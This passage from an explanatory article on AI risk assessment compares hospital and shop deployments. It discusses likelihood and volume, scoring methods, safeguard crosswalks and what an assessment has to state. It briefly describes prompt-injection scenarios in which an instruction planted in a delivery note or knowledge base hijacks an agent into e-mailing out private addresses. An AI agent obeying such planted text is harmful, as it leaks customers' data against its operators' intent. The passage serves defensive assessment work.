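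Krisper concludes that assessors should replace risk matrices with estimates of real quantities, while Cox recommends using matrices with caution and explaining the judgements behind them. Assessors can add, multiply and compare real quantities, but these don't make up for missing evidence, as the wide ranges in SaferAI's estimates show. Krisper also accepts that a forgotten cause is hard to detect with either approach. A matrix may still be good enough for one hospital that wants to start a discussion about its own risks.

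### Changes after the assessment

An assessment describes a system as it was on a particular day. The shop's agent can read customers' orders, which contain private data, and delivery notes, which anyone could have written. Suppose the shop later lets it send e-mails. The agent then has what the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted text, and a way to send information out. An attacker could now use an instruction in a delivery note to make the agent e-mail them other people's addresses. The model is the same and the change took only an afternoon, but a low leak-risk score from the month before no longer applies.

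Developers may also replace the model behind an agent without changing anything the user sees. The Frontier Model Forum says safeguards will need continuous reassessment. It lists giving agents a permission for one task and withdrawing it straight afterwards as an open research problem. If such temporary permissions become normal, an agent's permissions could change several times an hour, and an assessor would have to consider every permission the agent can obtain and which ones it can hold at the same time.

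For these reasons, last year's assessment of one product and this year's assessment of another are a poor basis for choosing between them.

### One harmful answer in a million

Suppose a model gives one harmful answer per million interactions, and two services use it in the same way.

| | Hospital service | Global service |
|---|---|---|
| Interactions a day | 2,000 | 5,000,000 |
| Harmful answers, on average | One in 500 days | Five a day |
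| Harmful answers a year | 0.73 | 1,825 |

If an AI system gives a harmful answer to one in a million patient questions at both a hospital and a much busier global service, an assessor who rates likelihood per interaction would call the harm extremely rare in both places. An assessor who rates it per year would find about an even chance of at least one harmful answer at the hospital and near certainty at the global service. Both ratings are valid, so a likelihood score is ambiguous unless it comes with a period or a volume. Volume doesn't change the risk to a patient asking one question, but it matters to the people responsible for all the patients.

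A rate this low is also hard to measure. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful answer, a tester needs about three million interactions. In normal use, the hospital would take just over four years to produce that many. The global service would take less than a day, but somebody would still have to recognise the harmful answer among the rest.

In *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* (2026), Microsoft uses the same arithmetic to argue that multiplying impact by likelihood "doesn't work for massively scaled systems", because something that happens once in a million interactions may happen thousands of times a day worldwide. People can then use a low likelihood as an excuse to dismiss a severe risk. Microsoft would prioritize risks by impact alone and use likelihood to choose the response. Staff can deal with rare, severe failures by hand, while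 frequent failures need automatic controls.

Microsoft is right about the danger, but its example uses the wrong unit for likelihood. At five million interactions a day, a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer produces an average of five harmful answers a day, so harm is likely. Multiplication works at any scale if likelihood is measured as the number of events over a period, but it fails if the assessor uses a rate per interaction, or a rank such as "rare", and leaves out the volume.

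Ranking by impact alone gives the same priority to an outcome that would kill someone every year and one that would do so every thousand years, so a team that can't fix both at once can't tell which to fix first. It also puts frequent small harms at the bottom. In the fuel example, mechanics following this rule would fix the ten-pound leak first. Still, the rule is useful when nobody knows the likelihood, as with a new agent, because it keeps a severe outcome on the list even if someone guesses that it's unlikely.

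The advice about responses is more useful for comparing deployments. The hospital and the global service would give the harmful answer the same priority, since the harm to a patient is the same. The hospital could plan for a doctor to investigate each case, but the global service would need software to find the five cases among five million interactions, even if people then handled them.

### Remedies and their costs

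A shared list of outcomes would deal with the simplest problem. Hospitals could agree to assess at least death, serious injury, leaked records and loss of service, and to divide them in the same way. Someone would have to negotiate the list and keep it up to date, and assessors may not look for outcomes that aren't on it. Adding a separate section for local outcomes would reduce that risk, but totals that include this section would not be comparable between hospitals.

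A scale can define its levels by counts of events. "Likely" could mean between one and ten harmful answers a year in this deployment, instead of "known techniques exist". The levels have to meet without gaps or overlaps. Krisper describes a car-safety standard in which one level means a few times a year for most drivers and the next means once a month or more for an average driver. It is unclear where six times a year belongs, or whether "most" means 51% or 90%. The main drawback of using counts is that they require data, which a new system doesn't have. And if the top level has no upper limit, two risks in it can still differ greatly, as with the fuel leaks.

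Nagaraja and Bahsi prefer to compare the change in a risk score before and after safeguards. This works for two designs of one system, but across different systems it favors those with higher initial scores. A product that goes from 7.5 to 5.3 has improved more than one that goes from 5.5 to 4.5, but the second still has the lower score. Anyone who publishes the change should therefore also publish the scores before and after safeguards.

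Damage per year accounts for volume of use and can compare the widest range of deployments, but it takes a lot of work to estimate, and the estimated ranges may overlap too much to rank the deployments. Money is also a poor measure of a death or a leaked diagnosis, so an assessor may need several units. Krisper recommends a loss exceedance curve, which plots the probability that losses will exceed each amount. Two curves can cross if, for example, one service is more likely to lose over $10,000 but the other is more likely to lose over $10 million. Which service is worse then depends on how large a loss the organisation can survive.

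A reference model helps separate the model's effects from those of its surroundings. Meta already tests new models alongside a reference class of similar ones. A hospital and a shop could put the same well-known model through the same attacks in their own systems. If the model leaks data in one and not in the other, the difference comes from the tools, permissions and guardrails. The tests take time and computing power, and the reference model soon becomes outdated. After a few model generations, it may fail at attacks or tasks that current models manage easily, and the comparison will not cover them.

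Having two people score the same deployment independently would show how much of a difference between assessments comes from the assessors. This can be fairly quick. Wunder and colleagues found that the median time for a CVSS score is five minutes. The hospital's prompt injection branch has seven steps to score, so a second person would need about 35 minutes, and fifteen branches of that size would take about nine hours. Finding a comparable flaw for each step would take longer. More than half of the study's participants said that co-workers always or often review their scores, but a reviewer who has seen the first score isn't independent. Publishing both scores is better than publishing the average, which hides the disagreement. Double scoring won't reveal a mistake that both people make, such as trusting the same outdated diagram.

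Assessors can also compare safeguards instead of scores. In May 2026, OWASP published a crosswalk, or table of matches, between its ten main risks for AI agents and AIUC-1, a standard for agents that outside auditors check. Schneider (2026), in *Threat modeling agentic AI*, explains how to use it with an attack tree:

1. Label each node of the tree with one of the ten risks.
2. Look up the requirements that the crosswalk lists for that risk.
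3. Choose a safeguard that meets a requirement and actually blocks the node.
4. If no requirement covers the node, keep a safeguard anyway and record the tree as the reason.

The planted delivery note and a planted instruction in the hospital's knowledge base would both get the label "Agent Goal Hijack". One requirement for that risk is to prevent unauthorised agent actions, so a buyer could ask the shop and the hospital for the same evidence. This requirement and one on restricting unsafe tool calls each appear under six of the ten risks, so they are a sensible place to start.

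The crosswalk includes a warning that it "identifies relevance, not sufficiency". For example, one piece of evidence for the requirement on unauthorised actions is a configuration showing which services the agent may reach. The shop's agent is allowed to reach the refund tool, so the shop could supply that evidence and still lose money to split claims. The crosswalk also lists eight gaps in the standard. The standard changes every quarter, so two certificates from different quarters may cover different things. Schneider found that the crosswalk still cites a requirement that has since been removed from AIUC-1.

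### What both assessments have to state

No remedy works unless readers know what each assessment covered. The table shows the minimum, with invented entries for two of the systems.

| Fact | Hospital assistant | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | A patient gets a harmful drug recommendation | The shop pays a refund it doesn't owe |
| Who chose it | Doctors and patients | Managers |
| Who bears the loss | Patients | The shop |
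| Causes included | Attacks and accidents | Attacks only |
| Boundary | Everything from the login page to the doctor's decision | The agent and the refund tool |
| Version and date | Model, tools and permissions on 1 October | Model, tools and permissions on 15 November |
| Safeguards in place | Prompt filters, approval by a doctor | Employee approval above $50 |
| Volume | 2,000 questions a day | 500 chats a day |
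| Unit and period | Harmful recommendations a year | Undeserved refunds a year |
| How the assessors combined their estimates | Questions a year × chance of harm per question | Attempts a year × chance of success |
| Scorers and their estimates | Two people, separately: 0.5 and 3 | One person: 40 |

Readers still can't rank these two systems without deciding how many undeserved refunds matter as much as one harmful recommendation. But they can see that the shop's figure of 40 excludes refunds the agent issues by mistake. They can also see that the hospital's two scorers gave estimates that differ sixfold, so a rival assistant with an estimate of two a year is not clearly better or worse than the hospital's.
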